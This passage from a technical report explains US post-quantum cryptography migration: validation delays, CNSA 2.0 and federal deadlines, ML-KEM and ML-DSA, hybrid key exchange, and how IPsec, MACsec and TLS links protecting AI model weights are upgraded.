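A stronger criticism is that, despite the delay, certification often doesn't examine the code most likely to fail. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, a program that starts many embedded devices and sometimes checks their firmware. The security company Binarly, which Hurst advises, found flaws in how U-Boot reads firmware images before and during that check. Such start-up code often lies outside the module's boundary, so a vendor can wait a year for a certificate that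 provides little assurance about it.

Testing can even introduce a fault. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) describes a certified YubiKey, a small device for logging in, that was weaker than the consumer model because of its mandatory self-tests. Yet the same article supports keeping validation as a minimum requirement for purchases, because validation drove many worthless encryption products off the market. NIST's early survey of the flaws that laboratories found also supports keeping it. The CMVP is now waiting for laboratories to answer its comments on 52 modules, but this is weaker evidence because many of the comments may concern paperwork.

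The first validation of an encryption engine built into a card or drive seems worth waiting for, because the design rarely changes and a mistake in the silicon is hard to repair. Waiting is much harder to justify for firmware that attackers can reach. When a serious flaw becomes public, leaving it open for months to preserve a certificate is almost certainly riskier than running patched firmware without one, and NIST advises patching.

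### The order to speed up validation

In June 2026, Executive Order 14412 gave NIST 180 days, until 19 December, to revise the CMVP's processes "to the extent appropriate" to speed up validations. NIST did not appear to have published a response by early December. NIST's draft guide on automation came out two months before the order, and the queue was already shrinking by then. A faster government review would not shorten the laboratory stage.

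## Which algorithms must replace RSA and elliptic curves, and by when?

The executive order that told NIST to speed up validation also requires civilian agencies to stop relying on RSA and elliptic curves in their most important systems. They must replace key establishment by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031. NSA's rules for National Security Systems take effect sooner, starting with new purchases on 1 January 2027. Under both sets of rules, the main replacements are ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and AES stays in use.

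### Why a quantum computer breaks RSA but not AES

An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N can work out the private key. In 1994 Peter Shor showed how a quantum computer could factor such numbers.

Dividing the powers of a smaller number a (a, a², a³ and so on) by N leaves remainders that eventually repeat. With N = 15 and a = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 respectively with 15, and these are its two prime factors.

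For a 2,048-bit N, the period can be hundreds of digits long, and an ordinary computer has no quick way to find it. A quantum computer can work on a vast number of exponents in a single quantum state and make them interfere, so that a measurement reveals the period. A variant of the method breaks elliptic curves, where the private key is the number of times the owner added a fixed point on the curve to itself. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys, so breaking them probably takes a smaller quantum computer.

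AES has no known pattern of this kind. The best general quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, searches 2^256 keys in about 2^128 steps. The steps must run one after another, and at a billion a second they would take about 10^22 years. A million machines sharing the work would finish only a thousand times sooner. An AES engine in a network card or drive can therefore stay in service if it supports 256-bit keys.

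### Traffic recorded today

An eavesdropper who records a connection today gets both the encrypted traffic and the public values the two machines exchanged to agree on its AES key. Years later, a quantum computer could recover one side's private value from the recording, compute the key and decrypt the traffic. Upgrading the connection in the meantime does not protect traffic already recorded. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to an NSA press release quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026).

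The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule of thumb compares two periods. If the years the data must stay secret plus the years the migration will take exceed the years until a quantum computer can break RSA and elliptic curves, some of the data will become readable too soon. An agency that needs ten years of secrecy and four years to migrate is already late if such a computer arrives within 14 years.

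It is harder to say how long a model's weights need protection. The weights may lose most of their commercial value within a few years as newer models appear, but a thief who wants the model's dangerous capabilities might still find them useful. A lab that sends checkpoints between sites over links keyed with RSA or elliptic curves risks an attacker recording the traffic and decrypting it while the weights still matter.

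Stored checkpoints are less exposed, because a self-encrypting drive like Samsung's uses symmetric encryption from the password down to the data. They are still at risk if a key server sends the drive's password over a connection that an eavesdropper can record.

A signature forged in 2035 does not help an attacker log in to a system in 2026, so signatures, unlike encrypted traffic, are not worth recording now to attack later. This is a good reason to replace key establishment first. But a partial upgrade achieves much less for signatures than for key establishment. Stern's NSA slides, *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (2026), give the example of a network that has upgraded 99% of its devices. About 98% of its connections are then safe from being recorded and decrypted later, since both ends have to be upgraded (0.99 × 0.99). But an attacker can still impersonate someone using the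 credentials of any device in the remaining 1%.

### When could such a machine exist?

Estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million qubits, the machine's basic units, and about eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025) cut the number of qubits to under a million by allowing the computation to run for just under a week. The newer estimate assumes that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. Further improvements to the method could reduce the number of qubits again without better hardware.

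GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, states that today's quantum computers cannot break RSA or elliptic curves, but that most industry experts expect a machine that can, possibly as soon as the 2030s. Forecasts differ widely because nobody knows how fast qubit numbers will grow or how many qubits an attack will need. NSA says it does not know when such a machine will arrive, but it is acting now because military systems stay in use for decades and their data can need protection for decades more.

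### The replacement algorithms

NIST published three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024.

| Standard | Algorithm | Purpose | Size | Mathematical basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 203 | ML-KEM | Key establishment | 1,568-byte public key and 1,568-byte reply for ML-KEM-1024 | Structured lattices |
| FIPS 204 | ML-DSA | Signatures | 4,627-byte signature for ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices |
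| FIPS 205 | SLH-DSA | Signatures | 7,856 to 49,856 bytes per signature | Hash functions |

The elliptic-curve signatures that NSA has required until now are only 96 bytes long. Their replacements are larger, which matters little for a long file transfer but can cause trouble in protocols designed for short opening messages.

ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. The receiver chooses a secret list of small numbers, s, and publishes a grid of random numbers, A, along with t = As + e, where e is a list of small random errors. Anyone could find s with school algebra if e were left out, but the usual methods magnify the errors until the answer is useless.

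To send a secret m, the sender picks a fresh list of small numbers, r, and sends back two values:

- u = Aᵀr + a small error
- v = tᵀr + another small error + m

The receiver computes v − sᵀu, which cancels the large terms and leaves m plus a small amount of noise. Each bit of m is either 0 or about half the largest value the arithmetic allows, so the receiver can remove the noise by rounding.

Mathematicians call this a lattice problem, because finding s amounts to finding a nearby point in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM uses a "structured" lattice, in which the entries of A are polynomials instead of single numbers. This makes its keys far smaller than those of FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of comparable strength whose public key is about 21,500 bytes. But attackers might also be able to exploit the structure.

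SLH-DSA is NIST's backup in case of a breakthrough on lattices. Such a breakthrough wouldn't affect it because it depends only on hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint. However, it is slow and its signatures are large. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, describes it as a "robust fallback". The same guidance lists ML-DSA signatures as 1 to 2 KB, which is too low, since the smallest in FIPS 204 is 2,420 bytes.

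### What AI-assisted codebreaking found in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for NIST standardization. Finding the attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs, although experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. By September, Claude had also helped to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. Neither result breaks a chosen standard. HAWK relies on a different lattice problem from ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and nobody had deployed it. With the best published method for ordinary computers, factoring a 2,048-bit RSA key would take tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. The HAWK attack does suggest that surviving a few years of human review is weaker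 evidence of security than it used to seem.

In November, Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack that slightly weakens the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, according to Otto (2026) in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. These are presumably ML-KEM and ML-DSA. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the company saw no practical consequences for today's systems but said the work did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards.

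In December, new findings suggested that the older algorithms might be at more immediate risk. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies have not disclosed their methods. They say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. US agencies described the discoveries as a threat "alongside" quantum computing, which suggests that exploiting them may not require a quantum computer. The agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

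It is not public which algorithms are affected. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, was briefed on the findings and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. NSA's guidance suggests a narrower problem, at least for now. NSA tells operators to remove several methods that were never approved for National Security Systems and suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet be upgraded. It would be unlikely to recommend that if it expected RSA of this size to be broken soon.

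NSA (2026) has told owners of National Security Systems to speed up their migration immediately, although the formal deadlines appear unchanged. Those deadlines do not apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, but both plan to migrate their own systems by the first half of 2027, more than three years before the civilian deadline for key establishment. They plan to migrate their critical systems sooner.

Overall, the year's results favour migrating. The known problems with lattices are theoretical and small, whereas a quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves completely, and the unpublished weaknesses may affect them sooner. But the results are also a reason not to build any one algorithm permanently into a system. OMB tells agencies to make their systems "cryptographically agile", for example by putting the choice of algorithm in a configuration file so administrators can change it without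 waiting for new software.

### The deadlines for civilian agencies

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), also known as IR 8547, sets out NIST's plan for retiring the old algorithms and was finalized in October 2026. NIST will "deprecate" RSA and elliptic curves after 2030, meaning that agencies may still use them but must accept some risk. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), this applies at every approved key size. The 2024 draft would have deprecated only the weaker sizes, such as 2,048-bit RSA, at that stage. After 2035 NIST will disallow the old public-key algorithms, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

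Executive Order 14412 sets earlier deadlines for "high value assets", which agencies designate under an OMB programme, and "high impact systems", where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do severe damage. These systems must use post-quantum cryptography for key establishment by 31 December 2030 and for signatures by 31 December 2031.

The order excludes National Security Systems from the inventory on which these deadlines depend. A separate presidential memorandum, issued ten days earlier, gave the Committee on National Security Systems and NSA authority over them. According to the White House text, the order still requires NSA to report to the President each year on those systems' progress.

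OMB had 90 days to issue guidance and took two. Its memorandum of 24 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days, until 22 October, to submit migration plans, and divides the work into five phases:

- **2026 to 2027:** find out where the agency uses vulnerable cryptography, and plan.
- **2027 to 2028:** run pilots and migrate some priority systems.
- **2028 to 2030:** finish replacing key establishment in priority systems.
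- **2031:** replace signatures in priority systems.
- **By 2035:** migrate everything else, depending on risk and on what vendors sell.

OMB also extends the priority list to any other system with highly sensitive data. Agencies must support TLS 1.3, the version best suited to the new algorithms, by 2 January 2030. They must also identify equipment that can't support post-quantum cryptography and prioritize replacing it.

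GAO checked whether 24 agencies had prepared an inventory, a funding estimate and plans for testing, and none had fully done all three. The findings come from a restricted version of the report issued in September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up since.

The order's proposed rule for contractors is not due until 19 December, and it would bind nobody until it became final. Egan, Leiter and colleagues, in *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation*, expect the requirement to spread through the government's suppliers to much of the wider economy by 2030. That seems plausible for software and cloud companies that sell one product to everyone, but it is less clear that the requirement would reach equipment a company buys for its own use, such as a training cluster.

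### CNSA 2.0

Besides AES-256, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, NSA's suite includes SHA-384 and SHA-512 for hashing. NSA also allows two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. Vendors may use SHA-3, a newer family of hash functions, only for jobs inside a device, such as checking its firmware at start-up.

Firmware signatures are the most urgent part of the migration. A device often checks its firmware with a public key and a verification routine built into its hardware. If that routine supports only RSA or elliptic curves, no update can fix it, and an attacker with a quantum computer could sign malicious firmware that the device would accept. A network card with an excellent AES-256 engine could fail for this reason alone. Stern therefore asks vendors to ensure that all new hardware can at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, which probably requires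 a quantum-resistant signature at the root of its start-up checks.

LMS and XMSS suit this job because cryptographers have long studied hash-based signatures and validated versions are already on the market. However, an LMS or XMSS key is a bundle of one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. The signer must keep a perfect record of which ones it has used, even after restoring a backup. NSA therefore requires National Security System signers to use validated hardware and will not grant waivers. A device that only checks signatures keeps no such record, so algorithm testing is enough.

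NSA has also ruled out several alternatives that NIST supports. It does not approve SLH-DSA for any use in National Security Systems, and it does not expect to add FN-DSA, a compact lattice signature scheme that seems harder to implement well. NSA argues that each extra algorithm makes it harder for systems to work together. Ivezic (2024), in *NSA Updates CNSA 2.0 Guidance After NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Standards*, agrees that a short list suits an organisation of NSA's size, but contrasts it with Germany's choice to keep SLH-DSA as a hedge against a breakthrough in attacks on lattice schemes.

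That contrast looks more important after November's lattice results. If someone broke structured lattices, LMS and XMSS could still protect firmware, but CNSA 2.0 would have no general-purpose public-key algorithm left. NSA did its own analysis of the algorithms and may have good reasons for its confidence, but outsiders can't check them because much of that analysis is presumably secret.

### The dates for network equipment

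NSA has published several overlapping timetables. Its original 2022 announcement set dates by product type, and Ivezic's article reproduces them. The Committee on National Security Systems later set general dates in its Policy 15, and Stern's March 2026 slides summarise the current position.

| Date | 2022 dates for VPNs and routers | Policy 15, as NSA describes it | NSA slides, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
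| 2026 | Support and prefer CNSA 2.0 | None | None |
| 1 January 2027 | None | New acquisitions must comply | New acquisitions must be quantum-resistant |
| 2030 | Use CNSA 2.0 exclusively | By 31 December, phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | All equipment should be capable of quantum resistance |
| 2031 | None | By 31 December, CNSA 2.0 is mandatory | All systems should be quantum-resistant |

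Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different meanings of "support", "prefer" and "exclusive use". Equipment "supports" CNSA 2.0 if it can run the algorithms. It "prefers" CNSA 2.0 if it chooses those algorithms whenever the other end can run them too. "Exclusive" use means refusing all other algorithms, which prevents an attacker from tampering with the opening messages to make both ends use an older one.

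The 2022 schedule requires exclusive use of CNSA 2.0 in VPNs and routers by 2030, whereas Policy 15 does not make it mandatory until the end of 2031. Stern notes that particular product lines may have their own timelines and that the general dates are the default. On that reading, the 2030 date still applies to VPNs and routers. The safest plan for their owners is to turn off the old algorithms by 2030 and treat 2031 as the last possible date. It is unclear whether a server's network card counts as traditional networking equipment, so the general dates may apply to it.

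The purchasing deadline will have the most immediate effect. NSA's December advisory came less than a month before the deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Few products are ready, and Hurst's count of validated ML-KEM and ML-DSA modules included no network cards or drives. Stern said that NSA would rewrite all its Protection Profiles by the end of 2026. At a minimum, the new profiles will require a quantum-resistant way to update the product, and many will require more.

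### Exceptions and waivers

Almost every date in Policy 15 applies "unless otherwise noted". NSA can note an exception in the profile for a class of product, and with so few validated products, it will probably need to do so often at first. A product already validated against a NIAP or CSfC profile stays approved until that validation ends, even if it uses the older CNSA 1.0 algorithms, but its owner must still report the system to NSA as vulnerable.

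Other owners have less flexibility. The update to Policy 15 cancelled eight years of earlier waivers. Systems that did not meet CNSA 1.0 had six months to comply with CNSA 2.0, or 90 days to request a new waiver. Authorising officials must report any deviation to NSA.

Some systems can avoid public-key cryptography by using pre-shared keys, which are secret symmetric keys that an operator installs at both ends in advance. NSA considers this a better short-term defence than unvalidated post-quantum algorithms, provided the system follows published standards. OMB, in its appendix, advises civilian agencies to avoid "symmetric-key-based protocols" but gives no reason. The reason may be the work involved, since every pair of machines needs its own secret, which someone must deliver and replace. This is manageable for two data centres joined by a fibre link, but much less so for thousands of servers.

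### Should the old and new algorithms run together?

A hybrid runs an old algorithm alongside a new one. In a hybrid key exchange, the two machines establish one secret with elliptic curves and another with ML-KEM, then feed both into a function that produces the AES key. An attacker has to break both algorithms to read the traffic.

NSA does not require hybrids and generally does not want them in National Security Systems. It is confident in ML-KEM-1024 and expects hybrids to cause more problems than they solve. Both ends have to support the same two algorithms and combine them in the same way. The extra code makes mistakes more likely. Users would also have to migrate again later to remove the old algorithm.

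The main exception is IPsec's key-exchange protocol, IKEv2. ML-KEM-1024's public key is too large for IKEv2's first message, which is unencrypted, so NSA plans to let the two ends perform a smaller exchange with an older algorithm and then run ML-KEM-1024 under the protection of that exchange. NSA does not rely on the older algorithm for security.

Civilian agencies have more freedom because OMB lets them decide whether to use hybrids, though it calls them an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap". According to Ivezic, IR 8547 confirms that a module with a hybrid key exchange can obtain FIPS 140 validation.

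The discoveries of 2026 strengthen the case for hybrids somewhat. A flaw in ML-KEM that an ordinary computer could exploit would expose a connection that relied on ML-KEM alone, while a hybrid would still have its elliptic-curve half. That half would offer less protection if the unpublished weaknesses affect elliptic curves, and none against a quantum computer. NSA's concern about complexity still applies, but less to a company that can use a well-tested library than to a department with thousands of different systems.

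A company that wants to satisfy both sets of rules cannot rely on OMB's example of a hybrid for TLS, which combines the elliptic curve X25519 with ML-KEM-768. A civilian agency could use this hybrid, and it would protect recorded traffic against a future quantum computer. But CNSA 2.0 requires National Security Systems to use the larger ML-KEM-1024, and NSA has made no general exception for hybrids in TLS.

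## How are IPsec, MACsec and TLS links made quantum-resistant?

AES can already protect the data on all three kinds of link, so engineers mainly have to replace the steps that give the two ends a shared key and prove who they are. IPsec and TLS include those steps, but MACsec relies on a separate login protocol or on a key that an operator installs in advance. The main practical problem is that quantum-resistant keys and signatures are much larger than those the protocols were designed for.

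### IPsec: a key too big for the first message

IKEv2, IPsec's key-exchange protocol, opens with an exchange called IKE_SA_INIT, in which each end sends the other an unencrypted public value, usually in a single UDP packet. An ordinary network packet holds 1,500 bytes, and the IP, UDP and IKEv2 headers take up 56 of them. The remaining 1,444 bytes are too few for an ML-KEM-1024 public key, which is 1,568 bytes long.

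The network can split an oversized packet into fragments, but only the first fragment carries the port numbers that firewalls use to decide what to let through, so many firewalls drop the others. IKEv2 has its own method of splitting messages, defined in RFC 7383 (RFCs are numbered specifications published by bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF). It encrypts each piece separately so that the receiver can discard forgeries. It cannot split IKE_SA_INIT messages, because the two ends do not yet share a key.

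Smaller versions of ML-KEM cause less trouble. *Post-quantum Key Exchange with ML-KEM in the Internet Key Exchange Protocol* (Kampanakis, 2026) allows ML-KEM-512 in the first exchange because its 800-byte key should fit in one packet. ML-KEM-768 may or may not fit, depending on the network path. NSA requires the larger ML-KEM-1024, so systems that must meet its requirements need another solution.

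Two earlier specifications provide one. RFC 9242 adds an encrypted exchange, IKE_INTERMEDIATE, after the first, and RFC 9370 lets the two ends establish several keys in succession and combine them. Guthrie and Jenkins (2026), in *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for IPsec*, apply these to National Security Systems:

1. **IKE_SA_INIT.** The two ends establish a temporary key with the elliptic curve P-384 or with classical Diffie-Hellman, an older method. They also announce that they support IKE_INTERMEDIATE and IKEv2's own fragmentation.
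2. **IKE_INTERMEDIATE.** The initiator creates an ML-KEM-1024 key pair and sends the public key, encrypted under the temporary key and split into pieces that fit. The responder uses it to wrap a 32-byte secret and sends back 1,568 bytes. Both ends mix the secret into a new set of keys.
3. **IKE_AUTH.** Each end sends a certificate and an ML-DSA-87 signature, encrypted under the new keys. The two ends then set up the first tunnel for data, which uses AES-256.

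The two ends use ML-KEM-1024 whenever they later establish a fresh key. Guthrie and Jenkins chose the older algorithms for the first step so that new equipment can still connect to equipment that supports only CNSA 1.0, although that step could have used a small quantum-resistant algorithm.

An eavesdropper who records all this and later breaks P-384 with a quantum computer can decrypt the second exchange. That exchange contains only an ML-KEM public key and a wrapped secret, which are useless without the private key, so the identities in the third exchange and the data in the tunnel stay secret.

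If both ends still accept connections without ML-KEM, an attacker with a quantum computer could try to force them back to the older algorithm. Kampanakis notes that the attacker would have to control the traffic between them and break the first key exchange before the negotiation finished. The simplest defence is to refuse any connection without ML-KEM. NSA's profile does this in its compliant mode, but operators lose the protection if they also allow a fallback for old equipment.

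### Adding a pre-shared key

Operators who cannot yet run ML-KEM can add a pre-shared key to an ordinary IKEv2 exchange, as described in RFC 8784 (2020). The two ends agree on a key with elliptic curves as usual, then mix in the pre-shared key, which an operator has installed on both. A quantum computer could recover the elliptic-curve secret from a recording of the exchange, but not the pre-shared key.

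RFC 8784 mixes in the pre-shared key too late to protect the whole exchange. The data in the tunnel is safe, but a future eavesdropper could decrypt the IKE_AUTH messages and learn which machines were communicating. RFC 9867, published in November 2025, mixes the key in during IKE_INTERMEDIATE, before the machines identify themselves. Guthrie and Jenkins prefer RFC 9867 but allow both, and they let operators use a pre-shared key on top of ML-KEM-1024. The key must be at least 256 bits long and come from an approved random number generator. A memorable passphrase would be much weaker, because an attacker who had broken the elliptic-curve part could test guesses against recorded traffic.

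Product labels can make the two approaches hard to tell apart. Cisco's conference slides (2026) use "quantum resistance" for IKEv2 pre-shared keys and "post-quantum" for algorithms such as ML-KEM. A buyer who needs CNSA 2.0 should therefore ask which algorithms a "quantum-resistant" router runs.

### MACsec: where the master key comes from

MACsec encrypts frames with AES, and its key protocol, MKA, is also symmetric. Both ends of a link hold a master secret called the connectivity association key (CAK). One end generates a random AES key for the traffic, encrypts it under a key derived from the CAK and sends it to the other. With 256-bit keys, none of this needs replacing to make the link quantum-resistant.

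A MACsec link's exposure to quantum attack depends on how its two ends get the connectivity association key (CAK). According to Cisco, they can use a pre-shared key or derive one from EAP-TLS, a login protocol that runs a TLS handshake before the network lets a device connect. If the handshake uses elliptic curves, an eavesdropper who records it and the traffic that follows can later use a quantum computer to work out the CAK, unwrap the traffic keys and decrypt every recorded frame.

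WWT, a technology reseller, links the quantum risk to the RSA and elliptic-curve certificates used in EAP-TLS. But TLS 1.3 creates the shared secret through a key exchange that is separate from the certificates, so a company can add ML-KEM first and replace its certificates later.

| | Pre-shared CAK | EAP-TLS 1.3 with ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography | None | ML-KEM for the key, ML-DSA for identity |
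| If a thief later obtains the long-term secret | The thief can decrypt any traffic recorded under that CAK | The thief can impersonate the device but cannot decrypt old recordings |
| Removing a device | Replace the key at the other end of its link | Revoke its certificate |
| Supporting systems | A safe way to deliver and replace keys | A certificate authority and usually an authentication server |
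| Availability | Existing equipment | New software on the devices and servers |

Pre-shared keys are more practical for MACsec than for IPsec in a large cluster. A cluster with 8,000 network cards, each connected to a switch, needs 8,000 MACsec keys plus some for the links between switches. IPsec between every pair of cards would need about 32 million keys.

In EAP-TLS, the handshake usually runs between the device and a central authentication server, which then sends the resulting secret to the switch. An eavesdropper who can decrypt that message does not need to break the handshake, so the connection between the server and the switch also needs quantum-resistant protection.

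### How long packet numbers last at 400 Gb/s

MACsec numbers every frame and uses the number in the AES-GCM initialisation value. The original design uses a 32-bit number, which allows about 4.3 billion frames. The times below assume a fully loaded 400 Gb/s link and account for Ethernet's overhead and the 32 bytes that MACsec normally adds to each frame.

| Data in each frame | Frames per second | A 32-bit number lasts | A 64-bit number lasts |
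|---|---|---|---|
| 46 bytes, the Ethernet minimum | 431 million | 10 seconds | About 1,350 years |
| 1,500 bytes | 32 million | 2 minutes 15 seconds | About 18,000 years |
| A RoCE packet carrying 4,096 bytes | 12 million | 6 minutes | About 49,000 years |

MACsec Key Agreement (MKA) has to supply a new traffic key before the current key's packet numbers run out. It normally starts when three-quarters have been used, which leaves about 34 seconds with 1,500-byte frames but only 2.5 seconds with the smallest frames. MKA sends its routine messages every two seconds, so a short delay could stop traffic on a link full of small frames.

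Common Criteria's *PP-Module for MACsec Ethernet Encryption* defines extended packet numbering as a way to keep using one key for more frames. The packet number grows to 64 bits, but each frame still carries only the lower 32, so the longer number takes up no extra bandwidth. The receiver works out the upper 32 bits from the frames it has already seen. Both ends have to support extended packet numbering, so anyone buying equipment for a 400 Gb/s link should check for it.

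### TLS: the common hybrid and NSA's profile

TLS runs over TCP, which splits large messages and resends lost pieces, so a large key does not need a special exchange. The client sends its public key in its first message, and the server answers with a wrapped secret. The server then uses the new keys to encrypt its certificates and a signature over the conversation so far, and sends both to the client.

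The widely deployed hybrid for TLS combines X25519 with ML-KEM-768. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues) specifies it and two hybrids that use NIST elliptic curves. *Commercial National Security Algorithm (CNSA) Suite 2.0 Profile for TLS 1.3* (Becker and Jenkins, 2026) sets out NSA's profile for TLS 1.3.

| | X25519 with ML-KEM-768 | CNSA 2.0 profile |
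|---|---|---|
| Client's key-exchange data | 1,216 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Server's key-exchange data | 1,120 bytes | 1,568 bytes |
| Signatures and certificates | Any that TLS allows, usually RSA or elliptic-curve | ML-DSA-87 only |
| Encryption | Any that TLS 1.3 allows | AES-256-GCM |
| Recorded traffic safe from a quantum computer | Yes | Yes |
| Server safe from impersonation with a quantum computer | Only with new certificates | Yes |

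NSA's profile also bans early data, a feature that lets a returning client send data in its first message, because an attacker could record that message and replay it. Clients and servers may still connect to systems that do not follow the profile, but they must prefer the CNSA algorithms, and such connections do not count as compliant.

The order of the two secrets in a hybrid key exchange affects who can use it. TLS concatenates the secrets before deriving the AES key, and NIST's rules require only the first to come from an approved method running in validated code. X25519 is not an approved method, so its hybrid puts ML-KEM first and needs a validated ML-KEM implementation. The hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024 puts the elliptic curve secret first, so a civilian agency could use it with an existing validated P-384 module and unvalidated ML-KEM code.

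That is convenient while so few validated modules include ML-KEM. But the certificate would cover only the half of the exchange that a quantum computer can break, so the agency would have no official assurance about the other half.

### What the larger handshake costs

The table adds up the sizes of the keys and signatures in a TLS handshake where the server sends two certificates, its own and the issuing authority's. It leaves out names, dates and formatting, which usually add several hundred bytes per certificate.

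| Component | P-384 throughout | ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87 |
|---|---|---|
| Key-exchange data in both directions | 194 bytes | 3,136 bytes |
| Public keys in two certificates | 194 bytes | 5,184 bytes |
| Signatures on two certificates | 192 bytes | 9,254 bytes |
| Signature over the handshake | 96 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Total | 676 bytes | 22,201 bytes |

The CNSA 2.0 handshake is about 33 times larger, and signatures and certificates make up most of it. The server has to send 20,633 bytes, but on a new TCP connection it can usually send only about 14,600 before waiting for an acknowledgement, so it needs one more round trip. That might add 100 milliseconds between continents but much less than a millisecond inside a data centre.

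The handshake's size is negligible when moving model weights, since a 2-terabyte checkpoint is about 90 million times larger. It matters more for a storage system that opens thousands of short connections, but such a system can keep connections open or resume earlier ones. Resuming a session under NSA's profile requires a fresh ML-KEM-1024 exchange but no certificates, which cuts the 22,201 bytes to 3,136.

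Google reported in 2024 that an early version of the X25519 hybrid made the median handshake in desktop Chrome about 4% slower. This figure covers key exchange but not the much larger ML-DSA signatures. For IPsec, Kampanakis expects no noticeable effect because tunnels are long-lived and carry a lot of data. He gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound. NSA's IPsec profile adds one round trip when a tunnel starts and nothing to each packet afterwards.

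MACsec logins are more likely to fail. EAP-TLS sends a large message in pieces and waits for an acknowledgement after each one, and both ends normally send certificates. With two certificates on each side and 1,000-byte pieces, a CNSA 2.0 handshake would take at least 42 round trips. The IETF warned in RFC 9191 (2022) that many network devices abandon a login after 40 to 50 round trips. Storing the issuing authorities' certificates on the devices in advance would cut the handshake to about 28.

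### The dispute over ML-KEM on its own

NSA wants its TLS connections to use ML-KEM-1024 alone. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) specifies how to do this, but the IETF has long argued over whether to publish such a specification. According to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (Ivezic, 2026), a first round of formal comment ended in December 2025 without agreement. After a third round, in July 2026, the working group's chairs declared "rough consensus" and put support among established participants and experts at "roughly 7/10". When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to publish further details.

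NSA argues that a hybrid protects no better against a quantum computer than ML-KEM alone, and in most cases needs new standards and more validation. Other supporters, including the mobile phone standards body 3GPP and the IEEE group responsible for Wi-Fi, wanted a stable document to refer to. Dukhovni (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, adds that the specification only tells people how to use ML-KEM alone if they choose to.

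Opponents include the cryptographers Daniel J. Bernstein, Tanja Lange and Nadim Kobeissi. Their main concern is that if ML-KEM is used without a second algorithm, a flaw in it would expose years of recorded traffic at once. Lange also expects readers to treat any RFC as an endorsement, whatever caveats it contains. Lee (2026), in a mailing-list post with the same title as Dukhovni's, points out that the extra protection adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing.

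The X25519 hybrid adds 32 bytes in each direction. Adding P-384 to ML-KEM-1024 takes 97 bytes each way, less than 1% of the CNSA 2.0 handshake, so size is a poor reason to leave out the elliptic curve. NSA's concern about needing new standards is also weaker for TLS now that the IETF has published the hybrids, which it did in August 2026. Its other concern, that extra code brings extra mistakes, is still partly valid.

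Both sides cite Kobeissi's formal analysis of TLS. Connolly uses it to show that TLS stays secure when a sound algorithm of ML-KEM's type replaces the elliptic curve. Lee uses it to show that a hybrid makes up for the weaknesses of ML-KEM alone. These findings are compatible, because Connolly's assumes that ML-KEM is sound and Lee's concerns what happens if it is not. The two sides disagree about how much confidence ML-KEM deserves after a few years as a standard.

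Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that a bad random number generator shared by both halves of a hybrid undermines both. In ML-KEM, the server draws 32 random bytes and the client recovers them exactly. If the server's generator had a back door like the one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a malicious client could use those bytes to predict the generator's later output.

The IETF's public registry marks the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM-768 as recommended. It marks the entries for ML-KEM alone as "N", which means that the IETF has made no statement about their suitability. Ivezic advises using a hybrid by default and reserving ML-KEM alone for customers whose rules require it. This seems right for a company protecting model weights, because the hybrid adds almost no overhead and the weights might have to stay secret for years. NSA's own IPsec users get similar protection anyway, since IKEv2 mixes the elliptic-curve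 secret into the final keys.

### What is finished and what ships

NSA's purchasing rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, but several of the documents that CNSA 2.0 equipment depends on were still drafts at their last update.

| Specification | Latest status found |
|---|---|
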